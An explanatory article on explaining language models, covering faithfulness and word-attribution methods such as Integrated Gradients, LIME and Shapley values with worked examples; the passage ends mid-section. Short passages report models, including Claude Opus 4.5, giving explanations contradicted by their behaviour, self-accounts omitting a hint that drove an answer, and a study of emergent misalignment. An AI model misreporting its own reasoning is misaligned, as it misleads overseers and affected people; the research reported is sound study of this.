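# Explaining statistical language models: what explanations can and cannot show

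## What a statistical language model computes, and what explaining it could mean

A statistical language model is a computer program that learns numerical patterns from a collection of texts and uses them to assign probabilities. In the narrow technical sense, used in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, given the words so far. In a looser sense, the term also covers programs that sort whole texts into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Claude Shannon formalised word prediction around 1950, partly by having people guess a text letter by letter. Fred Jelinek's speech-recognition group at IBM coined the name "language model" some decades later. The large language models in today's chat assistants are neural networks that use a 2017 design called the transformer.

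Statistical language models now play a part in decisions about health, credit and the law, and the people affected often want to know why a model produced a particular output. The field that tries to explain these outputs is called interpretability or explainability, terms that many researchers use interchangeably. Its methods include scoring the words of an input, altering the numbers inside a network, and prompting the model to explain its output. How much any of these methods can explain depends on the model's computation, which for the simplest models can be written in one line.

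### A classifier that counts words

The simplest useful model of a text ignores word order. It counts how often each word on a fixed list occurs, multiplies each count by a number called a weight, and adds up the results:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are the counts, the w's are the weights, and b is the bias, a constant starting score. Since z can be any number, the classifier applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which converts it to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. This method is called logistic regression. Jurafsky and Martin describe training as starting with texts that people have labelled and adjusting the weights and bias until the classifier's probabilities fit those labels as closely as possible.

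A classifier that estimates the probability that a film review is positive might have a bias of +0.3 and weights of +1.2 for "excellent", −2.0 for "boring" and zero for every other word. For the review "Excellent but boring", the total is 0.3 + 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.5. Since σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38, the classifier gives the review a 38% probability of being positive and, with the usual cut-off of 50%, labels it negative.

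That sum is also the explanation, and it is exact. Anyone who has it can work out what the classifier would do with a different text. Removing "boring" raises the total to 1.5 and the probability to 0.82, while removing "excellent" lowers the probability to 0.15. "Boring but excellent" still gets 0.38, because order does not enter the sum. "Not boring. Excellent!" also gets 0.38, which any English speaker would call a mistake. The weights make the cause easy to see, since "not" adds nothing to the sum.

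The sum doesn't show why the weight for "boring" is −2.0. The word went with low ratings in the training reviews, but the weight would be the same whether dull films earn bad reviews everywhere or the collection came from one website whose angrier contributors favored the word. The weight also doesn't show that "boring" causes anything outside the classifier. Deleting the word changes the classifier's output, but the reviewer's boredom presumably produced both the word and the poor rating. If a studio persuaded reviewers not to use the word, the score would rise to 0.82, but viewers wouldn't enjoy the film any more than before.

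Even a readable weight can mislead readers about a word's importance. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) describes several words that tend to occur together and jointly predict an outcome, such as a disease code in hospital discharge letters. Each may get a smaller weight than words that matter less. In the film classifier, suppose that "boring" and "dull" always appeared together, equally often, in the training reviews. Weights of −2.0 on "boring" and zero on "dull" would then fit those reviews exactly as well as −1.0 on each, or zero on "boring" and −2.0 on "dull". But on "Excellent but boring", which lacks "dull", the three sets of weights give 0.38, 0.62 and 0.82.

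The three classifiers belong to what statisticians call a Rashomon set, the set of all models of a given class whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best. The name comes from the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Each classifier has an exact explanation of its own output, but the training reviews do not determine which word marks a bad review. The explanation is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the available evidence does not single out one explanation from several incompatible ones. Large models raise a similar problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations that language models write of themselves, cites evidence that models of comparable performance can give substantially different explanations for their decisions.

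### Predicting the next word by counting

A language model in the narrow sense has to choose among thousands of words instead of two labels. The oldest practical way to do it is again to count. An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word from the few words just before it; with a single preceding word it is a bigram model, and the estimate is a plain fraction:

P(next word | previous word) = count of the pair ÷ count of the previous word

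Jurafsky and Martin calculate word probabilities from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a system for finding restaurants in Berkeley, California. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times, and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is 0.33. Multiplying such probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence. For "i want english food", the product is 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or 0.000031. The 0.25 is the probability that a sentence begins with "i", and the 0.68 is the probability that it ends after "food".

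The model looks back only a word or two because most long strings of words have never occurred before, and even the whole web doesn't contain enough text to count what follows them. This means assuming that earlier words don't affect the next one, which is false of English. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", four words back, but a model that looks back two words can use only "the cabinet" to predict it.

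Citing the counts fully explains an n-gram prediction, but the counts reflect different kinds of facts, which the formula does not distinguish. The restaurant model favours verbs after "to", which reflects English grammar. It also favours sentences that begin with "I", which reflects how people ask a machine for help. After "want", it makes "chinese" about six times as probable as "english", which Jurafsky and Martin attribute to culture, meaning what people in Berkeley liked to eat. That comparison rests on only six occurrences of "want chinese" and one of "want english".

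### The transformer

Neural networks have neither the hand-picked word list nor the short memory of the earlier models. A transformer begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words are single tokens, but a 12-word German sentence in the textbook becomes 27 tokens. The transformer then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and adds information about the token's position. In the original transformer, each list held 512 numbers.

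These lists pass upwards through a stack of layers, also called blocks, from 12 to 96 of them or more. The list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of text is an activation. Each layer changes it in two steps. The attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position by itself. At its simplest, attention is a weighted sum:

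aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, over all positions j up to i

Here xⱼ is the list of numbers at position j, and αᵢⱼ is the share it contributes to position i. To find the shares, the network compares the lists in pairs and gets a score for each earlier position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Working transformers first multiply each list by learned matrices, and they run several such computations, called attention heads, in parallel. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". Here "it" could still be the chicken, which may be too tired, or the road, which may be too wide, and in their illustration both words have high attention shares.

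Each step adds its result to what was there before:

x(middle) = x + attention(x)
x(next layer) = x(middle) + feed-forward(x(middle))

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of language models, treats the additive form as critical for analysis because it makes an activation a sum of contributions from all the earlier parts of the network. The film classifier also adds up contributions, but its contributions come from words. Here they come from parts of the network, and what each part contributes depends on everything the earlier parts have added. Dividing the credit for an output among the input words therefore requires a further procedure, and the procedures in use do not all divide it in the same way.

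After the last layer, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the textbook's illustration, the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. To write text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the computation again. After "all" is appended, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

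Predicting the next token is thus also classification, with each token as a class, but the inputs to the sums are different. In the film classifier, somebody chose to count the word "excellent", whereas training determined what the 300th number in an activation at layer 40 represents, and that number may not represent anything we have a name for.

Training currently takes four stages. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Developers then train the network on instructions paired with good responses, on pairs of responses in which people or another model marked the one they preferred, and on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A high probability then reflects what the trainers rewarded as well as what the texts contained, which makes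 tracing an output to its origins in the data much harder than looking up a restaurant count.

The size of language models also makes them hard to explain. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (weights and biases), and the largest models have trillions. A person reading Llama's parameters at one per second would need about 12,800 years. Because Meta has published them, an exact account of every output exists in the full list of multiplications and additions that produced it. This list is as exact as the film classifier's sum, but it is far too long to be useful to a reader. Any explanation a person can understand has to leave out nearly all of it, and people disagree about what it may leave out.

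### Two routes to an explanation

One approach is to keep the large network and use a separate procedure after training to produce an account of its behaviour, called a post-hoc explanation. The other is to build a model that is interpretable by design, which means constraining its computation so that people can follow it, as with the film classifier. Whether that constraint reduces accuracy is disputed.

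Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation concerns one output, like the sum for "Excellent but boring"; a global one concerns the model's behaviour in general, like the full list of weights. Going from local to global is trivial for the film classifier but not for a transformer, where a word that pushed the output one way in this sentence may push it the other way in the next. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tabulates 24 methods for explaining large language models. It classes 19 of the 24 as post-hoc, meaning that they explain an output after the fact, while the other five work through the prompt or have the model write out reasons. It also classes 19 of the 24 as purely local. An explanation of a language model will therefore usually be an after-the-fact account of a single output.

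Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a model's inherent interpretability is a claim that must be tested with the same tools used to test post-hoc methods. Their example is attention. Many researchers took the shares αᵢⱼ as an explanation because they are part of the network's own computation, but later studies cast doubt on whether they show what drove the output.

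### Faithful and plausible

The property in doubt there was faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose someone trains a text generator on explanations that people wrote for their own judgements, then attaches it to the film classifier. For "Excellent but boring", it produces the explanation "The reviewer opens with praise, but the word 'but' signals that the complaint matters more." This is false of the classifier, which gives "but" a weight of zero and ignores word order, although it is a sensible reading of the review and may even be true of it. By contrast, the sum of the word weights for "Not boring. Excellent!" is a perfectly faithful explanation of the classifier's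 output, but it would convince nobody that the review is negative.

Anyone can detect a false explanation from this generator, because its weights are visible. With a large model, researchers have to look for indirect signs, for instance by changing the input and checking whether the explanation still holds. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes an example involving a driving dilemma. A model explained its decision not to swerve, but when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it swerved, contrary to its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question. Overall, though, the study found that the models' explanations did help predict their behaviour, so the example shows only that such failures happen, not that they are typical.

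Jacovi and Goldberg think explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. An explanation that sounded odd might have made the judge hesitate.

Defining faithfulness is easier than measuring it. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition in 2020 and instead reconstructed three assumptions behind the tests then in use:

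- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains them differently is then unfaithful.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent of one another.

None of these assumptions is safe. Two programs can sort a list into the same order using different algorithms, which counts against the first. The independence assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse, holds for the film classifier by construction but fails for a transformer, where attention mixes the words together. They also argue that strict faithfulness is the wrong target, because an explanation that a person can read is an approximation. On some inputs it will differ from what the model did, and a critic can always find such an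 input. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

### Three questions that need separate answers

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the model. Whether the model matches the world or the language it processes is a separate question, and so is whether a person understands something from the explanation. The film classifier's sum matches the classifier perfectly, but the classifier is wrong about how "not" works in English. A network may learn to connect professors with men if "he" repeatedly follows "The professor said that" in its training texts. A faithful explanation would report that connection accurately, but a reader could mistake it for a fact about professors.

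Most kinds of evidence bear on only one or two of these matters. A proof about a method of scoring words relates the scores to the function the model computes, and it holds whether or not that function is right about films. In tests with known answers, the experimenter plants a rule in a model and checks whether the explanation recovers it. The rule can be absurd, because the test only checks whether the explanation matches the model. Experiments inside a network show what its output depends on. If they find grammatical structure in the activations, they also bear on the model's match with language, though a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answers. Comparisons of accuracy test a model against labels or events, and an explanation of a very accurate model can still be false.

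A model's own account of its answer is evidence about the model only if there is some independent check on the account. As *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains, the model produces the account in a separate computation after the answer, and nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever led to the answer. Suppose researchers know that a hint changed the answer, but the account never mentions the hint. The second computation may have ignored the hint, or used it without naming it. The transcript is the same in both cases, so this is another failure of identifiability.

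Philosophical argument can establish what would count as understanding, but finding out whether a reader has gained it takes studies of people. Such studies are a poor guide to faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its output. The system highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, so their decisions improve. Measuring only those decisions would make the highlights look successful, although they have nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

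## How words are scored for their influence on an output

Working systems compute their highlights from the model's outputs or internal numbers, unlike Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system, whose highlights had no connection with the model. The result is an attribution, a set of scores for how much each input word contributed to an output. A positive score means the word raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered it.

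The film classifier needs no special method, because the terms of its sum are already scores. Other models have no such terms, so the scores have to come from comparing outputs, and the methods differ in what they compare. A text of two words is enough to show how. Suppose that a model rates texts on a scale where positive numbers mean praise and negative numbers mean complaint, and that it gives these ratings:

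| Text | Rating |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| good | +2 |
| not good | −2 |

Fixed word weights cannot produce this table. With −1 for "not" and +2 for "good", the phrase would get +1, which is 3 too high. The remaining −3 comes from the two words together, an effect that statisticians call an interaction and that here reflects negation. A method that gives each word one number has to assign that −3 to one of the words or split it between them.

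### Deleting a word

The simplest comparison is to delete a word, run the model again and subtract the new output from the old one. Without "not", the rating is +2, so "not" gets −2 − 2 = −4. Without "good", the rating is −1, so "good" gets −2 − (−1) = −1. These scores add up to −5, although the whole text is rated only 2 below the empty text. Deleting either word also removes the interaction, so both scores include its −3.

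Deletion can also miss an effect. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", and either word is enough for a bad rating, removing just one of them doesn't change the rating, so both words get a score of zero.

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) scored each word in film-review sentences by erasing it and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, which is the logarithm of the probability the network gave that label. Some words had negative scores, meaning that the network gave the correct label a higher probability without them. These included "revelatory" in an unfavourable sentence, "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", and "skip" in advice to skip work and see the film. Because the scores track the probability of the correct label, they show which words help the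 network to be right. Explaining a wrong output requires measuring the change in the probability of that output instead.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The numbers in a token's embedding can change by any amount, so gradients can measure a word's influence without deleting it. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes it for every word at once. However, the small change does not necessarily move the embedding towards that of any real word.

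Taking a gradient for "not good" requires ratings for texts in which a word is only partly present. Let n and g run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for "not" and "good". The simplest formula that agrees with the table is:

F(n, g) = −n + 2g − 3ng

The gradient is −1 − 3g for "not" and 2 − 3n for "good". At the full text, where both g and n are 1, the gradients are −4 and −1, the same scores that deletion gives. They match because this formula is linear in each word separately, which a real network rarely is. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x alone raised the output. Similarly, when a classifier is already almost certain, its best evidence may have a gradient near zero. Gradients are also unstable, so a variant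 called SmoothGrad averages them over several copies of the input with random noise added (*GrAInS*, 2025).

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids the flat region by collecting the gradient along a whole path:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the input and x′ is the baseline, the reference input against which the scores are measured. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the text. With the empty text as baseline, "not" and "good" fade in together, so n = g = α:

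- "not": ∫₀¹ (−1 − 3α) dα = −1 − 1.5 = −2.5
- "good": ∫₀¹ (2 − 3α) dα = 2 − 1.5 = +0.5

These scores add up to −2, the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores always add up to this difference, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. If the scores don't add up closely enough to the difference, the program needs more steps.

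The scores depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the product of two variables, and the same happens here. If the baseline is "good" instead of the empty text, only "not" changes along the path, so "not" gets −4 and "good" gets 0. Both results are correct for their own baselines.

The scores also depend on what the model computes for inputs that lie between real texts. The formula −n + 2g − 3ng² also matches all four ratings in the table, but Integrated Gradients now gives −2 to "not" and 0 to "good". Two models could therefore give the same output for every possible text and still produce different scores.

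### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which scores words using only the model's inputs and outputs. The program makes many copies of the text, deleting random words from each, and runs the model on every copy. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. It then fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present, with a limit on how many words can have a nonzero coefficient. Each word's coefficient is its score.

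"Not good" has only four copies. If the full text has a weight of 1 and the weight halves with each dropped word, the best-fitting linear model gives "not" a score of −3 and "good" a score of 0. If the weight instead falls tenfold with each dropped word, the scores are about −3.7 and −0.7, close to those from deletion. With equal weights, they are −2.5 and +0.5. Whether "good" counts for or against the text therefore depends on the weighting, which a reader of the explanation may never see.

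The fit is also inexact. With the halving weights, the linear model predicts −1.67 for "not good", where the real model gives −2. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too far from linear, even near one text, for any linear explanation to be faithful, but they note that the program can measure and report the error. Random sampling adds uncertainty, one of the concerns behind *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019). Guo, Wu and Yiu report in *Position*, a paper on explaining financial AI, that LIME's rankings vary significantly across repeated runs on the same input.

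Scores for the influence of individual words can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a pattern in the collection that was unrelated to religion.

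### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in 1953 to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. When the formula is applied to a text, the words are the players and the output is the payoff. Words are added one at a time, and each is credited with the change in the output when it is added. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

"Not good" has two orders. If "not" arrives first, the rating goes from 0 to −1 and then, with "good", to −2, so each word gets −1. If "good" arrives first, it gets +2, and "not" then takes the rating from +2 to −2 and gets −4. Averaging gives "not" −2.5 and "good" +0.5. In general:

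φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, where |S| is the number of words in S and n is the number of words in the text. v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present, minus its output on the empty text. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. For "not", the formula gives ½ × (−1) + ½ × (−4) = −2.5. It splits the interaction equally between the two words, so "not" scores −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 and "good" scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

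Shapley proved that this is the only division in which the scores add up to the total, interchangeable players get the same score, a player that never changes anything gets zero, and a player's score in two games added together is the sum of its scores in each. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought several existing methods, including LIME, into one framework called SHAP. They also found the weighting that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values. It puts infinite weight on the empty text and the full text, which forces the linear model to match the original model exactly on both.

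The uniqueness proof assumes v is already defined, so it doesn't determine what the model's output "without" a word should be. In SHAP, it is the average output over all inputs that share the known words. If only "good" is known, that average includes "very good" and "not good" in proportion to how common they are. Since this average is hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee offer a shortcut that fills in the missing words as if each word were independent of the others. Sarpong and Commey note that this shortcut matches the exact average only when the inputs are independent, which words in a sentence rarely are.

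Even the film classifier's scores change under this definition, because the baseline is now the average review instead of an empty one. With the shortcut, a word's SHAP score in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its count and its average count. If "boring" occurs 0.1 times in an average review, one occurrence scores −2.0 × 0.9 = −1.8 instead of −2.0. If "excellent" occurs 0.2 times on average, a review without it gets 1.2 × (−0.2) = −0.24 for that word.

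### Why "good" gets two signs

| Method | "not" | "good" | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | −4 | −1 | Change caused by the word when all others are present |
| Gradient (first formula) | −4 | −1 | Rate of change at the full text |
| Integrated Gradients (first formula, empty baseline) | −2.5 | +0.5 | Change collected as the words fade in together |
| LIME (weight halves per dropped word) | −3 | 0 | Slope of the best linear fit near the text |
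| Shapley | −2.5 | +0.5 | Average change when the word arrives, over all orders |

Deletion gives "good" a negative score because "not good" is a worse rating than "not" alone. Shapley gives it a positive score because half of the average comes from the case where "good" is added first and raises the rating. An editor who wants to know what cutting the word would do needs the deletion score, but dividing the whole −2 between the words requires scores that add up to it, as Shapley scores do. If a user interface highlights "good" in green under one method and red under the other, users can't tell from the color alone which score they are seeing.

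Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here, but not always. Suppose a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it stays the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline. Shapley gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective". Explanation methods also often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Neither Integrated Gradients nor Shapley reports the −3 itself.

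### Texts with missing words

Except for the plain gradient, all these methods need the model's output for a text with something missing, and that text may be unlike anything in the training data. Although a single remaining word such as "Good" can be a normal review, a forty-word review missing a random half of its words is not. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains models that read table entries written out as text, gives the example of "Age: 50". Masking the "5" can leave "Age: 0", which describes a newborn, so the model's output no longer shows how much the age mattered. *TabSHAP* therefore masks each entry as a whole.

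Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to unnatural inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains it by replacing the word with a special mask token. Every explanation now depends on the model's output for the mask, which never appeared in that training. That output depends largely on such things as the random starting weights, so the explanation does too. Another objection to unnatural inputs is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information disappeared or because the input looked strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal find this too weak, replying that for a particular trained model, the change was clearly caused by replacing the words.

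Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, on two text-classification tasks. They then removed the same random words (20%, 50% or 80% of them) in five ways, so that differences in accuracy came from the method of removal: cutting the words out, substituting a mask token, setting their embeddings to zero, blocking attention to them, or averaging over replacements proposed by another model. Masking and blocking attention did best. Zero embeddings did up to 10.45 percentage points worse than masking, and averaging over replacements was regularly more than 10 points below the best method, perhaps because the replacement words add new evidence. Adding texts with most of their words removed to the training data worked better. It improved accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by an average of 0.7 points. However,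 the model being explained is then different from the one people were using.

Researchers still disagree about whether masking a word removes its meaning without making the input unnatural. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) holds that it does, and gives the example of masking "green" in "He is a green hand". This depends on the model's training. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a text-diffusion model, which learns by filling in masked tokens at every position, also learns to treat a mask as an absence of information. Models that learn by predicting the next token, as most chat models do, have no trained equivalent, and they are not trained to interpret zero embeddings or padding either.

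Integrated Gradients has the same problem because its path begins at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the zero embedding as the baseline for text because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they acknowledged that it is not a valid input. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that the path from zero distorts the scores of large language models by concentrating them on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are, and concludes that the method performs poorly on these models. *GrAInS* finds it the most reliable of three gradient methods, but that ranking doesn't show that it is good in absolute terms. *GrAInS* also allows a masked baseline, which may partly explain why the two papers' findings differ.

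### The cost of exact scores

Deletion takes one extra run of the model per word. Exact Shapley values require a run for every subset of the words. That is 2ⁿ runs for n words, or 4 for "not good", about a million for 20 words and about 10³⁰ for 100. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 inputs. Guo and colleagues call exact token-level SHAP infeasible for transformers.

For a long prompt, a program can therefore approximate the scores by sampling random orders of arrival instead of trying them all. The result is right on average, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Scoring larger pieces of text also reduces the number of runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) scores whole documents that a search system has supplied to a language model, and uses about ten runs per document as a rule of thumb. Ten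 documents then take 100 runs instead of 1,024, though the approximation worsens quickly when the number of runs is low.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also looks for interactions between words, whose effects single-word scores divide among the individual words. The method runs the model on texts with random words masked, trains a set of small decision trees to predict the outputs, and uses the trees to identify the important combinations. For "not good", it would aim to report the pair as well as the words. The search is manageable because large combinations that matter usually contain smaller ones that also matter. An earlier method, *SPEX* (2025), needed about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs, and ProxySPEX needs roughly a tenth as many for the same quality.

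In tests with hundreds of inputs, ProxySPEX's account predicted the model's outputs about 20% better than single-word scores did. Butler and colleagues cite earlier work in which SHAP scores predicted outputs worse than guessing the average. Shapley values were not designed to predict outputs, however. For "not" alone, adding them up gives −2.5, while the model gives −1. The test texts also had masked words, so success on them is not quite the same as success on normal text.

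### Scores for generated text

A chat model produces hundreds of outputs to explain, one for each token of its response, while a classifier produces only one. Each token has its own attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues computed attributions for each output token of a translation network in 2017. When the network produced "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren", most of the credit for "und" went to the input word "and", and most of the credit for "Morgen" to "morning".

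*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes the Shapley method for models that read both images and text. The program keeps the model's response fixed and computes a separate set of Shapley values for each token in it, with the earlier response tokens supplied unchanged. This produces a grid with a row for each part of the input and a column for each output token. A 100-word prompt and a 200-token answer would give 20,000 scores. The grid can show changes during a response, such as a model using the image for the first few words and then relying on language patterns.

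The earlier tokens in a response complicate scoring because they also influence the tokens that follow. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the French sentence "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir" because they make an adjective likely. They should therefore receive credit in an explanation of why this token came next, but an explanation of where its meaning came from should credit "black" in the prompt. The same model and method can support either explanation, depending on which tokens the user allows to receive credit.

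When a model reasons in writing, a word in the prompt can influence the answer through the intermediate text. Suppose the model multiplies a price by a quantity, writes down a subtotal and then applies a discount. With the subtotal held fixed, changing the quantity in the prompt may hardly affect the final figure, so the quantity would seem not to matter. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces this indirect influence. If 70% of the influence on the final figure comes from the subtotal, and half of the influence on the subtotal comes from the quantity, the quantity gets 35%. Walker and Ewetz report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%. The shares for each token add up to 1 and cannot be negative, so the graph cannot show that a word made the output less likely. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) addresses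 the same problem more directly by scoring the sentences or tokens of the written reasoning alongside those of the supplied text.

Users often want one score per prompt word for the whole response. This is possible because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and a method can explain the change in that sum. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the log-probability of a fixed response changes when the chosen words are masked, then divides that change among them. The scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to exactly the measured change. In tests that hide a relevant passage in a long text, the method recovered 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of the passage than FlashTrace, a rival method.

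Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid masks altogether. Their score for a prompt token is:

A = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The lower probability is an average over every token that could stand in that position, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each one given the rest of the prompt. If the response has probability 0.20 with the actual token and 0.05 on average over the alternatives, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. For "not good", the alternatives to "not" would include words like "very", so the score compares "not" with other words a person might have written instead of with a gap. In principle, computing the average requires running the model once for every token in the vocabulary, which takes a lot of compute.

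In one case, Shilpika and colleagues checked the scores by changing the prompt. A small Llama model had given a garbled answer to a question about a spacecraft's launch, and part of the label "Passage" in the prompt had a negative score. The model gave "Sentence" a higher probability, and when the prompt used that label instead, the answer was clear. The study covered only seven prompts and eight models, none with more than 1.8 billion parameters, so how well the method works on the largest models is unknown.

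Other recent methods change what goes into the score. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik and Bastian, 2026) adds second derivatives, which record how the effect of one word changes as another word changes. In the first formula for "not good", the second derivative for the pair is −3, which is the interaction that the gradient alone cannot separate out. HETA combines second derivatives with the influence that passes between tokens across layers and the information lost by masking. Methods with similar names can also measure different things. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), TokenShapley computes Shapley values from the distances between activations in the last layer. Its scores therefore measure similarity inside the network rather than the change in an output when words are absent, which SHAP measures.

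### Counterfactual edits and training examples

A counterfactual is a changed version of an input, used to find how the output would have differed. A counterfactual explanation usually gives the smallest edit that flips the output. If ratings below zero count as negative, deleting "not" from "not good" flips the rating from −2 to +2, while deleting "good" leaves it negative at −1. The explanation is then "without 'not', the rating would have been positive". Anyone with access to the model can check this in one run, and the explanation doesn't have to divide the −3 between the words.

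Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for the fewest words whose removal would change a network's decision, because there were too many possible combinations to try them all. Their search allowed only deletions, but replacing a word, such as "not" with "very", might also change the decision. Several equally small edits can each change the decision for the same text, and the edited texts need not resemble anything a person would write. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, use the broader term "counterfactual intervention" for a family of methods that includes erasing words and altering the model's internal representations.

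All of these methods explain an output by its input. Training-data attribution instead explains it by the training examples responsible for it, and is needed to find out why "boring" has a weight of −2.0 in the film classifier. The direct method is again deletion, which here means removing a review from the collection, retraining the classifier and seeing how the weight changes. Redundancy is a problem here too, because either of two nearly identical reviews can seem unimportant while the other remains. Butler and colleagues found overlaps of this kind among training images, along with images that mattered more together than separately. Retraining a large language model after each deletion would take far too much computation, so the scores have to be estimated.

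*TAME* (2026) tests such estimates on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on flawed answers in a narrow field begins to behave badly more generally. It scores individual tokens in the training text. After ordinary training on the flawed answers, a Llama model gave misaligned responses 8.6% of the time. Leaving a random 40% of the tokens out of the training signal reduced this only to 8.0%, while leaving out the 40% with the highest scores reduced it to 0.4% and kept the model almost as coherent as before training. This comparison is good evidence that the high-scoring tokens, taken together, caused the bad behaviour, but it doesn't show which of them caused any particular response.

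## What has been proved about the limits of word scores

A Shapley value is an average, and very different numbers can have the same average. Model A is the model that rates "not good" at −2. Model B has no interactions and just adds −2.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good".

| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −2.5 |
| good | +2 | +0.5 |
| not good | −2 | −2 |

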